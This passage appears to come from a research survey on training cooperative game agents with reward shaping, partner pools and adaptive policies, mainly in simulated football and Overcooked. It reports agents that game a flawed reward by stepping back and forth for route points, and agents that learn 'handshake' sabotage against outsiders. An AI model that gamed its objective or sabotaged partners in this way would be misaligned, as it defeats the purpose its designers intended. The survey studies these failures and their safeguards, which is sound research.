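The weight on approaching the ball soon fell relative to the others. The weight on conceding fell towards zero early in training and rose again near the end, so the agents first learned to score and later to defend. The discount factors for goals and for moving the ball towards goal rose, which made the agents look further ahead, while the one for approaching the ball settled at a value that favoured short-term rewards.

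The agents' play changed in the same direction. At first both teammates ran straight for the ball. Later they ran at it less directly and spent more time at least five metres apart. The total number of passes stayed flat throughout training, but passes of more than ten metres became much more common, until they were as common as interceptions over the same distance.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much an agent's choice of action depended on the positions of the ball and the other players. They changed one position at a time in what the agent observed and calculated how much its action probabilities shifted. Early in training, the ball's position mattered far more than any other player's. After about 5 billion training steps, the other players' positions began to matter more, and for a time the teammate's position had more influence than either opponent's.

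In a separate test, the researchers gave one player the ball, put both opponents in front of it and placed its teammate on the left or the right. They counted successful passes and interceptions over 100 short episodes for each side. After 5 billion steps, the agent tried to dribble regardless of where its teammate stood. It completed 0 passes with the teammate on the left and 31 with the teammate on the right, and the opponents made 100 and 90 interceptions. After 80 billion steps, it completed 76 and 56 passes, and interceptions fell to 24 and 27.

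This is good evidence that the agents learned to use a teammate, but weaker evidence that they learned it because the weights changed. The researchers compared agents with and without shaping rewards, and with and without selection, but they didn't train a population with fixed shaping weights. More training and stronger opponents could have produced some of the same passing. The researchers also repeated one version of the experiment with three random seeds, and the settings they describe as changing consistently are a learning rate and a setting that encourages exploration, not the reward weights.

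### Extra rewards for teamwork

In a later DeepMind paper, *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) gave the players human-like bodies with 56 controllable joint movements. The players first imitated recordings of human movement, then practised drills such as dribbling and shooting, and finally played two against two. Three populations of 16 agents each went through this process.

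The researchers kept the four reward channels but rewarded a player for approaching the ball only when it was the closest on its team, so a second player gained nothing from this reward by joining the chase. Even so, both teammates crowded the ball during roughly the first day of training. By the end of the six weeks, both were within two metres of the ball for less than 15% of the time that at least one of them was. About 6% of touches were passes of at least five metres. In a test like the earlier one, the player with the ball kicked it towards its teammate's side 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing a side at random.

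Liu and colleagues then tried to encourage teamwork directly by adding a reward for kicking the ball towards a teammate and another for spreading out to control more of the pitch. These agents played well but generally worse than those without the extra rewards. Their running and ball control were similar, but the ball's average speed towards the opponents' goal was about 30% lower. A reward for kicking towards a teammate competes with kicking towards the goal whenever the teammate and the goal are in different directions.

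Selection could have reduced the new weights until they did no harm, but the researchers suggest that a population of 16 may have been too small. Each new reward has a weight and a discount factor, so the number of reward and drill settings to tune rose from 13 to 17, in addition to learning rates and similar settings. The researchers didn't try a larger population, so their explanation is untested.

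The humanoid study also formed teams differently. Each team consisted of two copies of the same agent, whereas the 2019 study drew different agents at random as teammates. In the earlier passing example, suppose one type of agent passes when it has the ball and runs when it doesn't, while another type dribbles and stays back. Each agent plays both positions equally often.

| Agent | Beside a pass-and-run agent | Beside a dribble-and-stay agent |
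|---|---|---|
| Pass and run | 90% | 25% |
| Dribble and stay | 25% | 60% |

If teammates are copies, selection always favours passing, because a team of passers scores on 90% of attacks and a team of dribblers on 60%. If teammates are drawn at random from the population, passing does better only when more than 35% of the agents already pass. Training with copies therefore makes it easier to find weights that work well together. But the passing agent selected this way scores on only 25% of attacks beside a dribbler, and training would not reveal this because the agent only plays with copies of itself.

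### Learning the reward itself

Some recent methods learn a new reward function during training instead of tuning the weights of an existing one. *ARMS* replaces a sparse reward with a dense one. The agents play for a while using the learned reward, and the method stores short segments of play. It then draws pairs of segments and trains a neural network to give more total reward to the segment that earned more under the original function. If R₁ and R₂ are the learned totals for two segments, the network's predicted probability that segment 1 is better is

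exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

The agents then return to playing with the updated reward, and the cycle repeats.

The paper proves that this preserves best responses and Nash equilibria if the learned reward ranks every possible course of play in the same order as the original and the game has no randomness. Both conditions are hard to meet, because a network trained on samples will get some comparisons wrong and football involves chance.

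When outcomes depend on chance, a learned reward can rank them correctly and still favor the wrong action. Suppose losing the ball is worth 0, keeping it 0.4 and scoring 1. A safe pass always keeps the ball, while a shot scores 30% of the time and otherwise loses it, so passing is worth 0.4 and shooting is worth 0.3 on average. A learned reward of 0, 0.2 and 1 puts the three outcomes in the same order, but passing is now worth only 0.2, so shooting looks better. A teammate who makes a run on only some attacks introduces the same kind of chance.

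The tests of *ARMS* used a 20-by-20 grid in which 8, 16 or 32 agents travelled to their own destinations without blocking one another. Agents earned points for following a planned route but received them only every 20 steps. When 16 agents were trained independently with PPO, their total under the original reward was 2,156 with the learned reward, compared with 1,307 with potential-based shaping and 1,213 without shaping.

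The agents that earned the higher total almost never reached their destinations. All 16 together reached about one destination every two episodes of 256 steps, because they had learned to step back and forth and collect the points for following the route. A reward learned by ranking play under a flawed reward can reproduce the flaw. When made to explore more, the 16 agents reached about eight destinations per episode. The researchers didn't publish the corresponding figures for the other methods. On 50 new maps, the agents trained with more exploration and the learned reward had about 2.0 collisions per step, compared with 2.9 without shaping and 3.0 with potential-based shaping.

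Baghi and colleagues also added a learned reward to their football agents. It helped the agents pass the early training scenarios in about half as many steps, but they never completed a stage of self-play. Against the scripted opponent, they had 60% more possession than the basic agents but attempted only 5.5 passes per match, compared with 27.9. They scored no goals, and the basic agents scored hardly any.

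A bonus for unfamiliar situations worked better. The bonus is based on the error one neural network makes as it learns to predict the output of another that never changes. This error is large in situations the team has seldom met and shrinks as they become familiar, so the bonus fades without a schedule. It can rise again if teammates develop a new way of playing. Agents with this bonus passed all ten early scenarios, compared with an average of 7.6 for the basic agents, and the researchers reported an overall gain in training efficiency of 18.8%.

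Giving every agent its own learned reward may not help. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (Akella, 2025) tested this on three agents that had to cover three landmarks. Agents with learned rewards scored −24.20 on average, compared with −23.19 for independent learners with only hand-made shaping, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.42). The experiment used only one task and three random seeds, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

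### Avoiding a weighted sum

In *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias*, Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025) keep the bonuses separate from the true reward. Each agent has one policy for each bonus and another for the true reward. A controller chooses which policy acts at each step, and it learns only from the true reward. The policies share their experience, so what the agent encounters while pursuing a bonus can still help it learn the real task.

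They tested the method in a StarCraft battle with three soldiers on the learning side. The true reward was 1 for a win, and the bonus rewarded damage dealt, whether or not the soldiers survived. Agents that learned from the bonus alone, or from a sum of the two rewards, won about half their battles. With the controller, they won nearly all. An earlier method that trains two policies per agent did about as well as the controller. The controller removes the need to choose a weight for damage, but it still learns which policy to use with its training teammates.

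Another option is to limit the harm a poorly chosen weight can do. *MARS-RA* (2026) estimates how much agents contribute and uses these changing estimates as the potential for a bonus. The designer still has to choose the bonus's weight, but a poor choice can't change the best response.

A designer could also screen weights before a long training run. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) trains a neural network to predict how much sparse reward a set of shaping weights will lead to.

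### Partners from outside the population

Both DeepMind studies evaluated their agents against separately trained opponents, but neither tested them with teammates from outside the training population. *ARMS* used new maps, but every agent on them followed the same policy. Baghi and colleagues tested their teams against a scripted opponent that the agents had rarely faced in training. Akella reported results only for agents that had trained together, as did Yang and colleagues.

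In the 2019 experiments, agents with a memory of earlier play seemed to do worse against outside teams than agents without one. Liu and colleagues suggested that the agents with memory had adapted too closely to how their own population played. The version that did best in a tournament among the trained teams also had more mixed results against outside teams. Unfamiliar teammates could cause similar problems.

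To find out whether the weights suit a new partner, a designer has to train a new agent beside that partner, as in the partner-swap test. Population-based training makes this harder because the weights change during training. The final weights give little reward for approaching the ball, so a new agent that started with them might take much longer to learn to reach it. Replaying the whole series of weights would give the new agent that early help, but the changes would be timed to the original population's progress, and the new pair might learn faster or slower.

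A designer could instead include fixed outside partners in the matches that determine the ratings, but the agent's results with those partners would need a separate rating. Suppose an agent wins 50% of its matches with its usual teammates and 30% with an outside partner, who appears in a tenth of all its matches. Its overall win rate is 48%, still above the 47% threshold, so selection based on the overall rate would not change its weights.

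## Choosing the partners to train with

An agent learns to cooperate with partners it hasn't trained with only if some of its training partners play differently than it does. Self-play supplies as many partners as the agent needs, but they all share its reward function and play the way it does.

### Why copies make poor practice partners

Self-play agents, which train with copies of themselves, make inflexible partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, using the example of two agents that meet head-on in a narrow kitchen. The agents can pass on either side, as long as both choose the same one. Copies settle on one side early in training, so the learner never meets a partner that prefers the other side and never learns to switch.

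Agents trained through self-play can score far lower with partners from other training runs. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four agents to spread out from the centre of a small grid to four destinations. A team can divide the destinations in 24 ways, and each self-play team settled on its own division. These teams averaged 990 points, but the average fell to 77 in cross-play, where agents from separate training runs play together.

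More self-play doesn't repair such weaknesses. In a competitive game, a copy of the learner earns points by exploiting the learner's mistakes, so the learner has to fix them. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, point out that in cooperative self-play, the copy learns to avoid triggering those mistakes. If the learner gets stuck whenever someone stands in a doorway, its copy learns to keep out of doorways. Both earn more reward, and the weakness stays in the finished policy.

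Training a larger group together may not produce varied partners, because agents that learn from a shared reward and from one another tend to develop the same style. The usual solution is a partner pool, a collection of trained policies that no longer learn. The learner plays with partners drawn from the pool and has to adapt to them, because they stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues suggested including models of human players in such a pool, but most later methods try to avoid using human data.

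### Different seeds and earlier versions

Strouse and colleagues, then at DeepMind, built a pool from self-play alone. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random seed. Save three versions of each: before any training, when it first reaches half of its final reward, and at the end.
2. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent with partners drawn from them at random.

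Partners trained from different random seeds have different habits, such as which side they pass on, and versions of a partner saved during training (checkpoints) have different levels of skill. Saving checkpoints requires no additional training.

The researchers tested the new agent in five Overcooked kitchens and compared it with agents trained on reduced pools. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game.

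| Test partner | All checkpoints | Finished partners only | Finished partners with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of a human player | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Including checkpoints from earlier in training made the largest difference. Part of this could come from pool size, since the pool of finished partners was only a third as large as the full pool. But varying the size of the partners' networks and whether they had a memory also helped, without enlarging the pool. The last row overstates the benefit of the full pool, which contained untrained partners much like those in the test.

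In a study with 114 participants, Strouse and colleagues found that people also scored higher with this agent than with one trained alongside a model of human play, and preferred it as a partner.

### Bonuses for being different

Separate runs can still end up with similar policies. A designer can push them apart by adding a bonus to each partner's reward. Maximum Entropy Population-based Training, a common method, pays a partner for actions that are unusual in the pool:

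bonus = −log(average probability of that action across the pool)

Taking an action that the pool's policies choose 90% of the time on average earns a reward of 0.11, while taking one they choose 10% of the time earns 2.3. Another method, Trajectory Diversity, compares how likely the policies are to produce whole sequences of play.

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) object in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* that such bonuses also reward surface differences that don't change the best response. For example, two pairs of cooks may divide the work identically but walk to the onions by different routes.

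The researchers measure difference by cross-play instead. If a new partner scores well with someone already in the pool, it adds little. Let J(a, b) be the score of a and b together, and let p be the share of future partners who will play in the new style. Suppose the pool is judged by how well its most suitable member does with each future partner. Adding a new policy n then raises the pool's average score by at least

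p × [J(n, n) − the highest J(n, m) for any m already in the pool].

For example, suppose the new style earns 200 points with a copy of itself and 10% of future partners will use it. If the best existing member earns 190 points with it, the guaranteed gain is only 1 point. If the best existing member earns 20, the gain is at least 18.

In CoMeDi, Sarkar and colleagues train each new policy to score high when paired with itself and low when paired with its most compatible predecessor. Rewarding low scores also creates an incentive to sabotage the game, so the method includes a safeguard against this.

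### Partners who want something else

Seeds and diversity bonuses produce partners who still pursue the game's reward, but a human teammate may have other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the problem in an Overcooked kitchen called Distant Tomato, where the cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are further away, so onion soup is the better choice, and every partner in a fictitious co-play pool learned to make it. The agent trained with this pool learned to make only onion soup. When a person was filling a pot with tomatoes, the agent added onions and ruined the soup.

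More seeds would be unlikely to produce a tomato cook, because the game's reward does little to favor one in self-play. Changing the reward makes such strategies easier to find. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a version of the stag hunt. Two players who hunt the stag together get 4 points each, and a player who hunts it alone loses 100. A player who hunts a hare gets 3 if the other hunts the stag, and 1 if both hunt hares.

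Hunting the stag is the better choice only if the partner does so more than 99% of the time. Two learners will both learn to hunt hares unless at least one starts above that level. With random starting policies, the chance that both learn to hunt the stag is therefore at most 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. Tang and colleagues instead drew the payoffs at random, trained a pair on each altered game, and evaluated the trained pairs under the original payoffs. They proved that the probability of at least one pair learning to hunt the stag is at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ for N altered games, or 99.4% for ten.

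*Diversity is Strength* applied a similar idea to football, giving some agents in its training pools an extra reward for keeping the ball. The resulting agent won both tracks of a 2022 competition, but it had trained with agents from the pools as opponents, not teammates. The pools also included agents that used other algorithms and inputs, so the win is little evidence of what the rewards alone contributed.

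### Hidden-Utility Self-Play

Yu and colleagues used random rewards to create teammates. Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, works as follows:

1. List the events that a player might care about, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup. Draw a random weight for each event. The weighted events add up to a hidden reward.
2. Train a partner to maximise this hidden reward while a second agent, which learns alongside it, maximises the game's real reward. Keep the partner, and repeat with new weights.
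3. Count the events that each partner causes, and remove partners whose counts are too similar.
4. Train the final agent with partners drawn from the remaining pool. This agent receives only the real reward.

The third step is necessary because many different weights lead to the same behaviour, as the partner-swap calculations showed. The filter starts with one randomly chosen partner and repeatedly adds the one whose event counts differ most from those already chosen. In this invented example, it starts with A:

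| Partner | Onions put in pots | Tomatoes put in pots | Dishes picked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 12 |

The differences from A add up to 1 for B, 21 for C and 18 for D, so the filter adds C. Next, the differences from both A and C total 21 for B and 37 for D, so it adds D. If the pool has room for three, the filter leaves out B. The real filter also scales the counts so that frequent events don't dominate.

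Two partners who walk around the kitchen in opposite directions could have identical counts, so this filter might discard one of them. The full pool partly makes up for this, since only half of its 36 partners have hidden rewards. The other half pursue the game's reward with the bonus for unusual actions.

Yu and colleagues proved that for any fixed policy, some hidden reward makes it part of a Nash equilibrium. The guarantee is weak because a reward of zero for everything makes every policy a best response. In practice, the pool's contents depend on the list of events and on which policies the training finds.

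#### Tests with scripts and people

The clearest result comes from Distant Tomato, where the agent averaged 277.9 points beside a scripted cook who kept putting tomatoes in the pot. Three agents trained on pools without hidden rewards earned between 15.6 and 23.3. The researchers made sure the script differed from every partner in the pool.

The advantage was smaller when the partner's preference caused less trouble. With a scripted partner that spent half its time on tomatoes and half trying to deliver soup, the agent earned 234.6 points and the others earned between 164.8 and 180.4. With learned models of human players in three onion-only kitchens, the agent clearly led in one and roughly matched the best alternative in the other two.

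Yu and colleagues then recruited 60 volunteers and divided them among five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely with each agent and ranked the agents by helpfulness, then tried to score as many points as possible. The free play matters because people told to score high may adapt to the agent and hide their own preferences.

In free play, people clearly preferred the new agent, which was trained with hidden rewards. When they played for points, all the agents did about equally well in two of the simpler kitchens. In a kitchen with three pots and several recipes, teams with the new agent averaged 382.5 points, compared with 317 to 324 for the others. The other agents tended to neglect the middle pot, while the new one collected 5.6 soups from it per game.

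In Distant Tomato, only this agent ever added a tomato to a pot already partly filled with tomatoes, doing so 1.4 times per game. It still put a wrong ingredient in a pot 0.21 times per game, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the other agents. When playing with people who preferred onions, it scored about as well as the others, so learning to help tomato cooks had not made it noticeably worse at the usual strategy.

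The 60 people were spread over five kitchens, an average of only 12 per kitchen, so small differences between agents are uncertain. The tomato result with the script is much too large to doubt for this reason, but it comes from a kitchen that the researchers designed to expose the problem.

Both variety and filtering mattered. Without filtering, the pool grew from 36 partners to 54, but the final agent did worse in two of the three kitchens tested. Leaving out the partners who pursued the game's reward hurt performance in Counter Circuit, the most complicated of the three. The varied partners also made learning noisier. Training was unstable with 50 or 100 games running in parallel and failed completely in three kitchens, so the researchers ran 300.

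The designer also has to know which events people care about. If the list of events leaves out tomatoes, the random weights can't directly produce a partner who likes them.

### Partners shaped by another designer

Partners with the same goal can behave differently because their designers chose different shaping weights. Powell, Yu and Tokekar studied this case in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026). Every partner received a reward for delivering soups, but the bonuses for intermediate steps differed between partners.

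They used six shaping rewards in Overcooked. Three were for actions: putting an ingredient in a pot, picking up a dish and picking up a soup. The others were for being close to the dish dispenser, a pot or a soup. Each weight could range from 0 to 10. The researchers compared four ways of choosing ten sets of weights:

- **Language model:** Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the game's code and the results of 41 earlier sets, and proposed ten that should be both effective and varied.
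- **Predictor:** a small neural network learned from the same 41 results to predict the sparse reward. It rated 1,000 random sets, and the researchers kept the best ten.
- **Stratified sampling:** the range of each weight was split into ten equal bands, and each band was used exactly once across the ten sets.
- **Random choice:** every weight was drawn independently.

For each set of weights, the researchers trained a population with Trajectory Diversity, together with one agent that learned to play well with everyone in it. This gave them ten such agents. At each step of a test game, the ten agents voted and the team's player took the most popular action.

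The test partners came from a standard algorithm and had randomly chosen weights. The table gives the average sparse reward in three kitchens. For the "same weights" row, the researchers trained ten populations with identical weights and let their agents vote.

| Training | Random3 | Random0 Medium | Unident S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified sampling | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Predictor | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
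| Language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Random choice | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Same weights, ten populations | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| One population | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.9 |

Stratified sampling and the predictor outperformed the vote with identical weights by 62% to 119%. Both sides of the comparison had ten populations and a vote, so the difference is a fair measure of what varied weights add.

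Part of the improvement over a single population comes from voting and the additional training. In Random3, ten populations with the same weights raised the score from 20.6 to 67.4, and varying the weights raised it to 131.4. Voting and extra training therefore account for about 42% of the gain there. The figures are 48% in Random0 Medium and 24% in Unident S, using the best method in each kitchen.

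A studio would have to pay for all ten populations and then run ten networks for every decision. Voting can also interrupt a plan. If half the agents vote to walk clockwise and half counter-clockwise, a small change in the votes could make the player turn around. Training one agent on all ten populations might avoid this, but the researchers didn't test it.

The test partners also suited the method, because their rewards used the same six features as in training, with weights drawn from the same range. No weight was negative, so no partner received a penalty for any of these events. The results show that the agents can handle new combinations of familiar preferences. A partner who cares about something outside the six features would be a harder test.

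The very low scores of Hidden-Utility Self-Play are weak evidence against the method. It did about as well as a single population, whereas Yu and colleagues had found large gains in some kitchens. It had no vote among ten agents, and the kitchens and partners were different. It is also sensitive to settings such as the number of parallel games, but the researchers used the defaults and didn't investigate why it did so badly.

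Covering a wide range of weights was not enough to ensure good results. The predictor's ten sets covered 63% of the available range on average, less than any other method's, but did best in two kitchens. Random choice covered 92% and did worst of the four methods in two of the three kitchens. Some random weights produced poor agents, and others were nearly duplicates. The predictor avoided weights predicted to fail, although 41 examples are few for judging combinations of six weights.

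### Partners who avoid certain states

Kang and colleagues create different partners without listing events. They penalise each partner for getting close to one or more chosen states, so it has to find another way to do the job. For example, a cook discouraged from using the upper corridor may learn to carry onions through the lower one.

With penalty coefficient α, and a small constant ε that prevents division by zero, the partner's reward is

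game reward − α × Σ 1/(distance to blocked state + ε).

One network plays the role of all these partners, because it receives the blocked states as an extra input. The learner plays half its games with copies of itself and half with blocked partners. It gets the game's ordinary reward, but not the blocked states as input.

Blocking the wrong state can make a partner useless, as when a cook can't approach the only dish dispenser. The method therefore estimates how much each block lowers the partner's expected return, ΔV, and chooses blocks with probability proportional to exp(−β × ΔV). β starts at 0, so every state is equally likely to be blocked, and rises to 1 during training. A block that lowers the return by 0.1 is then about 18 times as likely to be chosen as one that lowers it by 3.

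In the task with four destinations, agents trained this way averaged 957 points in cross-play, compared with 236 for fictitious co-play. The cross-play partners had trained with the same method from different seeds, which makes them easier to work with than unrelated partners. But Kang and colleagues also tested their agent with 40 people in five Overcooked kitchens, where it had the highest average score in every kitchen and the fewest collisions per delivery.

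In Counter Circuit, the full method had an average cross-play score of 168. The score fell to 119 when every state was equally likely to be blocked throughout training, and to 38 without blocked partners. Training only with blocked partners gave 69, so the copies were useful too. Blocking one state at a time usually worked best, because more blocks restricted the partners too much for them to do their job.

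### Partners who create openings

Differences between partners don't help much if none of them can cooperate well. This can happen when the sparse reward requires a long chain of actions. For example, in a kitchen called Pipeline, the agents have to pass onions along before anyone can put them in a pot.

*Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) adds a reward for influence when training the partner pool. At each moment, the method identifies the action expected to change the team's situation most, based on the positions of agents and objects and on who is holding what. One network predicts how likely a teammate is to take that action within the next few steps. A second network makes the same prediction given what the agent just did. The influence reward is the increase in probability from the first prediction to the second, averaged over the agent's teammates, with any decrease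 counted as zero.

Suppose an agent puts an onion on a shared counter. This raises one teammate's probability of making the important next move from 0.2 to 0.7 and leaves the other's unchanged. The agent receives the average increase, (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. The teams in the pool also receive the bonus for unusual actions, so that they don't all adopt the same chain.

Sheng and Paleja first tried rewarding hand-offs directly. Some agents then passed objects back and forth without making progress, as one would expect from a flat bonus for passing. The influence reward is less direct, but it isn't potential-based and doesn't guarantee useful teamwork. To steer the final agent toward good play, they add another reward when the team's play starts to resemble that of the highest-scoring teams in the pool.

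In Pipeline, the agents scored 231.7 in teams of two and 148.3 in teams of three, about 17% more than agents trained on a pool with only the diversity bonus. In a kitchen where the first points were easy to earn, plain self-play did slightly better. The three-agent Pipeline teams also scored less than a simple hand-designed strategy, so the influence reward only partly solved the problem of finding long chains.

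A study with 30 people compared the method with two alternatives in three kitchens. Ten people each played with an agent, and twenty played in pairs with an agent as the third cook. The new agent did significantly better than both alternatives in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size: Pipeline with one person and Forced Coordination with two. Since the method changed both the partner pool and the final training, these results don't show how much of the improvement came from better partners.

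### Partners the learner handles worst

A fixed pool may contain dozens of partners that the learner has already mastered. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) creates new partners during training, each targeting the learner's current weaknesses.

Choosing the partner with whom the learner earns the least would select people who do nothing at all. ROTATE instead looks for high regret:

regret = return of the best response to this partner − return of the learner with this partner

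These invented partners show the difference:

| Partner | Best response earns | Learner earns | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Unfamiliar style | 180 | 20 | 160 |
| Does nothing and blocks the pot | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner can learn the most from the partner with the unfamiliar style, because another agent could earn 160 more points with that partner than the learner does. The learner can't improve its score with the third partner, so that partner's regret is zero.

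Each round has two phases. In the first, the learner stays fixed while a new partner and its best response train to make the regret large. In the second, the new partner joins the pool, and the learner trains with partners drawn uniformly from all those created so far. When it trained without the old partners, the learner did worse with unfamiliar teammates in five of six tasks, probably because it forgot what it had learned earlier.

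Always training a learner with the partner it does worst with could also waste time. Suppose two players must each pick up one of two objects at the same moment, and succeed only if they choose different ones. One partner always takes the left object and another always takes the right. If the learner can't tell them apart beforehand, no policy does well with both, and more training with the worse one can't fix that.

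Wang and colleagues found that ROTATE had the highest average score with unfamiliar teammates in five of six tasks. It takes a lot of computation, because every round trains a new partner and a new best response from scratch.

### When difficult partners become saboteurs

Choosing partners for high regret can reward sabotage, because a partner can work perfectly with its own best response and ruin every game with the learner. If the best response earns 200 and the learner earns 0, the regret is 200, more than for any partner in the last table. Rewarding partners for low cross-play scores creates the same incentive.

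An agent can learn to sabotage any partner except its usual teammate, and Sarkar and colleagues call one way of doing this a handshake. A cook puts a plate in an odd place at the start of the game. Its usual teammate picks the plate up, and they make soup normally. If the plate stays there, the cook knows it is playing with an outsider and gets in the way. The cook and the outsider may have compatible strategies, but the sabotage lowers their cross-play score and makes their strategies look completely different.

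Saboteurs make bad training partners because the learner earns nothing whatever it does, so it can't discover which actions would help a cooperative partner. They may also make the pool look more varied than it is. Lauffer and colleagues tested two methods that minimise cross-play scores in Cramped Room. The agents earned 220 and 240 points with their own partners but only 1 or 2 in cross-play, because they stood in front of the plate dispenser. With a method that prevented sabotage, agents earned 240 in both cases, which suggests that this small kitchen has few truly incompatible strategies.

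#### Hiding whether the partner is an outsider

CoMeDi's safeguard is meant to make handshakes unreliable. Some training games begin with a random mixture of moves from usual and outside partners. At a random moment, the usual partner takes over without notice, and from then on the agent earns points for cooperating. An agent that starts blocking the kitchen as soon as it sees an odd move will lose points in these games.

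The safeguard doesn't always work, since CoMeDi was one of the two methods whose agents blocked the dispenser. CoMeDi may still produce a useful pool of partners. It was the strongest of the existing methods that Wang and colleagues compared with ROTATE.

*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) describes a related approach, in which a learned model of the game simulates many possible continuations from both kinds of play. To measure sabotage, the researchers added a boundary to a simple game, so an agent could spoil a match by crossing it. Their agents did this less often than CoMeDi's and scored about as well with their own partners. The test can detect only this obvious kind of sabotage.

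#### Requiring a partner to be competent

ROTATE pays the partner for doing well with its best response as well as for regret. In the simplest version, the partner maximises

regret + λ × return of the best response.

Let M be the highest return that any partner allows its best response, and m the lowest return that any partner can force on the learner. Wang and colleagues proved that a partner who maximises this sum lets its best response earn at least

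(λM + m)/(λ + 1).

With M = 200 and m = 0, the guaranteed return is 100 for λ = 1 and 150 for λ = 3.

This guarantee covers only games in which the partner plays the best response from the start. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot chef in a narrow corridor. It cooks well, but stops for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. A partner who always keeps its distance can earn full points, so the robot passes the test. A learner that approaches it once can't finish another dish, and neither could anyone who took over from the learner.

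ROTATE therefore also measures competence from states that the partner reaches with the learner. The partner may use a style the learner doesn't know, but a suitable teammate should still be able to do well from those states.

The researchers tested this in a five-round game where players earned a point when both chose H or both chose T. Either player could also choose S, which cost a point and ended the game. Partners trained for regret measured only from the start of the game were almost certain to choose S in more than a third of the game's 341 situations, while ROTATE's partners almost never chose it.

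Weighting competence too heavily can make the partners too easy to play with. In Counter Circuit, higher weights on competence raised the learner's scores with its training partners, but the learner did best with unfamiliar teammates at intermediate weights. In a simple foraging game, higher weights raised its scores with both groups. Designers therefore have to tune these weights for each game.

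#### Requiring a partner to suit someone

Lauffer and colleagues instead require each partner to be a best response to at least one possible teammate. Suppose the learner can pass left or right, and its partner can run left, run right or sit down. A matched pass and run earn 1, a mismatch earns 0 and sitting down earns −1. A partner chosen only to lower the learner's score would always sit down, and the learner would earn −1 whichever way it passed.

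Sitting down isn't the best response to any passer, so the rule excludes it. If the learner always passes left, the hardest partner the rule allows runs right. That partner at least gives the learner a reason to try passing right. If the learner passes left and right equally often, it earns 0.5 on average with either runner.

To enforce the rule, the method gives each difficult partner its own training teammate, called a manipulator. The partner trains only to score well with its manipulator. The manipulator adjusts its play so that the partner learns habits that will cause trouble for the learner. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator.

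Lauffer and colleagues used this method to look for weaknesses in a Cramped Room agent that earned 240 points when paired with a copy of itself. They found a partner with whom the agent earned only 4.6. The partner walked around the kitchen counter-clockwise, while the agent acted as if everyone would go clockwise, so they blocked each other. Walking counter-clockwise is sensible, and a person might well do it.

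The two rules exclude different partners. The robot chef could be a best response to a teammate who always keeps out of its way, even though it is useless once it has stopped. A clumsy cook might meet ROTATE's requirement without being a best response to any teammate.

Clumsy partners can be worth keeping, as the checkpoints in fictitious co-play show. A learner can often make soup despite an untrained cook, and it may learn to do more of the work itself. But in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can finish a soup alone, the learner can learn as little from an untrained partner as from a saboteur. Before adding a partner to the pool, a designer can train a best response to it, both from the start of the game and from situations the learner reaches. If even the best response earns almost no reward, the learner has little to gain from practising with that partner.

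## Training one policy that adapts to its teammates

An adaptive policy infers what its partner is like from the game so far and changes its behaviour to suit. Training with a varied pool of partners doesn't guarantee this, because the agent may learn one way of playing that does fairly well with everyone.

Researchers use "adaptable" in several senses. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that a policy may cope with new conditions as it stands, by responding to what it observes, after some further training, or only after complete retraining. A teammate in a commercial game has little time for further training, so most of the methods below fix the network's weights in advance and change only the agent's memory during a match.

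### The objective

At the start of each training game, the designer draws a partner z from the pool with probability p(z). Let J(π, z) be the expected return when policy π plays with partner z. The agent learns to maximise

Σ p(z) × J(π, z).

The sum covers every partner in the pool, but the agent has only one policy, and nobody tells it which partner it has. It chooses each action based on everything it has observed and done so far, so it has to treat two partners alike until they do something different.

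*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark from the University of Texas at Austin and Google, weights every partner equally, so the objective is the mean return over partners. With unequal weights, the agent can neglect rare partners and lose little return, because a partner who appears in 1% of training games has only 1% of the weight in the objective.

### How sure the agent needs to be

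In the earlier attack-or-cover example, attacking earned 0.36 beside the passive partner and 0 beside the attacking one, while covering earned 0.14 and 0.54. If the learner meets both partners equally often, always attacking earns 0.18 per spell of play and always covering earns 0.34. An agent that knew which partner it had would earn (0.36 + 0.54)/2 = 0.45. Adapting to the partner can therefore add at most 0.11 per spell over always covering.

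Let q be the probability, given the history, that the partner is passive. Attacking is the better choice when

0.36q > 0.14q + 0.54(1 − q),

which requires q to be above 0.54/0.76, or 71%. The threshold is well above one half because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Attacking beside an attacking partner loses 0.54, while covering beside a passive one loses only 0.22.

Bayes' rule gives the value of q. Each observation multiplies the odds that the partner is passive by

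chance that a passive partner does this / chance that an attacking partner does this.

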